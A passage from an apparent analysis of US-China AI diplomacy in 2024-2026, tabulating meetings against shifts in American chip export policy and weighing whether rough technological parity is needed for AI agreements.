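The governments reached these agreements without parity, and American officials did not claim otherwise. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that China was probably many years behind in building its own advanced chips. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead has made the talks easier, because it gives him more freedom to approve them. If Chan is right, parity might make an American president more reluctant to talk to China about AI.

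The talks have also survived large swings in American chip policy.

| Meeting | What it produced | American chip policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | Washington tightened controls about two weeks later |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold a dialogue | Washington had eased controls on the H200 |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Washington still allowed H200 sales under licence |
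| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent's account of an understanding on military AI | Washington had restricted remote access to chips three days earlier |

Chinese officials reportedly refused to discuss AI safety in Geneva unless Washington lifted its chip controls. By November 2026 they were willing to talk within days of a new US restriction, although the foreign and commerce ministries objected to the restriction and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing may have become more worried about AI. It may also have wanted to protect the trade truce and its relationship with Trump, in which case the AI agreements were partly a by-product of that effort. It isn't clear from the public record which mattered more.

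A supporter of the parity argument could say that China resumed talks because it had nearly caught up. The timing makes this somewhat plausible, since Chinese models did very well on public rankings in the spring of 2026. But China had already agreed to the Lima commitment in 2024. McGuire, by contrast, told a panel that the narrow gap makes cooperation harder, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship can currently support.

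The record is consistent with the narrower version of the parity argument, in which only ceilings require rough equality. The two countries are unequal in AI and have agreed on no ceilings. This is weak evidence for the argument, because the record would look the same if they were never going to agree on ceilings, even at parity. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

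Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They need to extend their trade truce by 10 January, and a new Congress takes office the same month. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in Congress to press for stricter chip controls. If the AI talks remain part of the trade consultations, the officials who still have to define what counts as an incident will also be dealing with the truce and chip controls.
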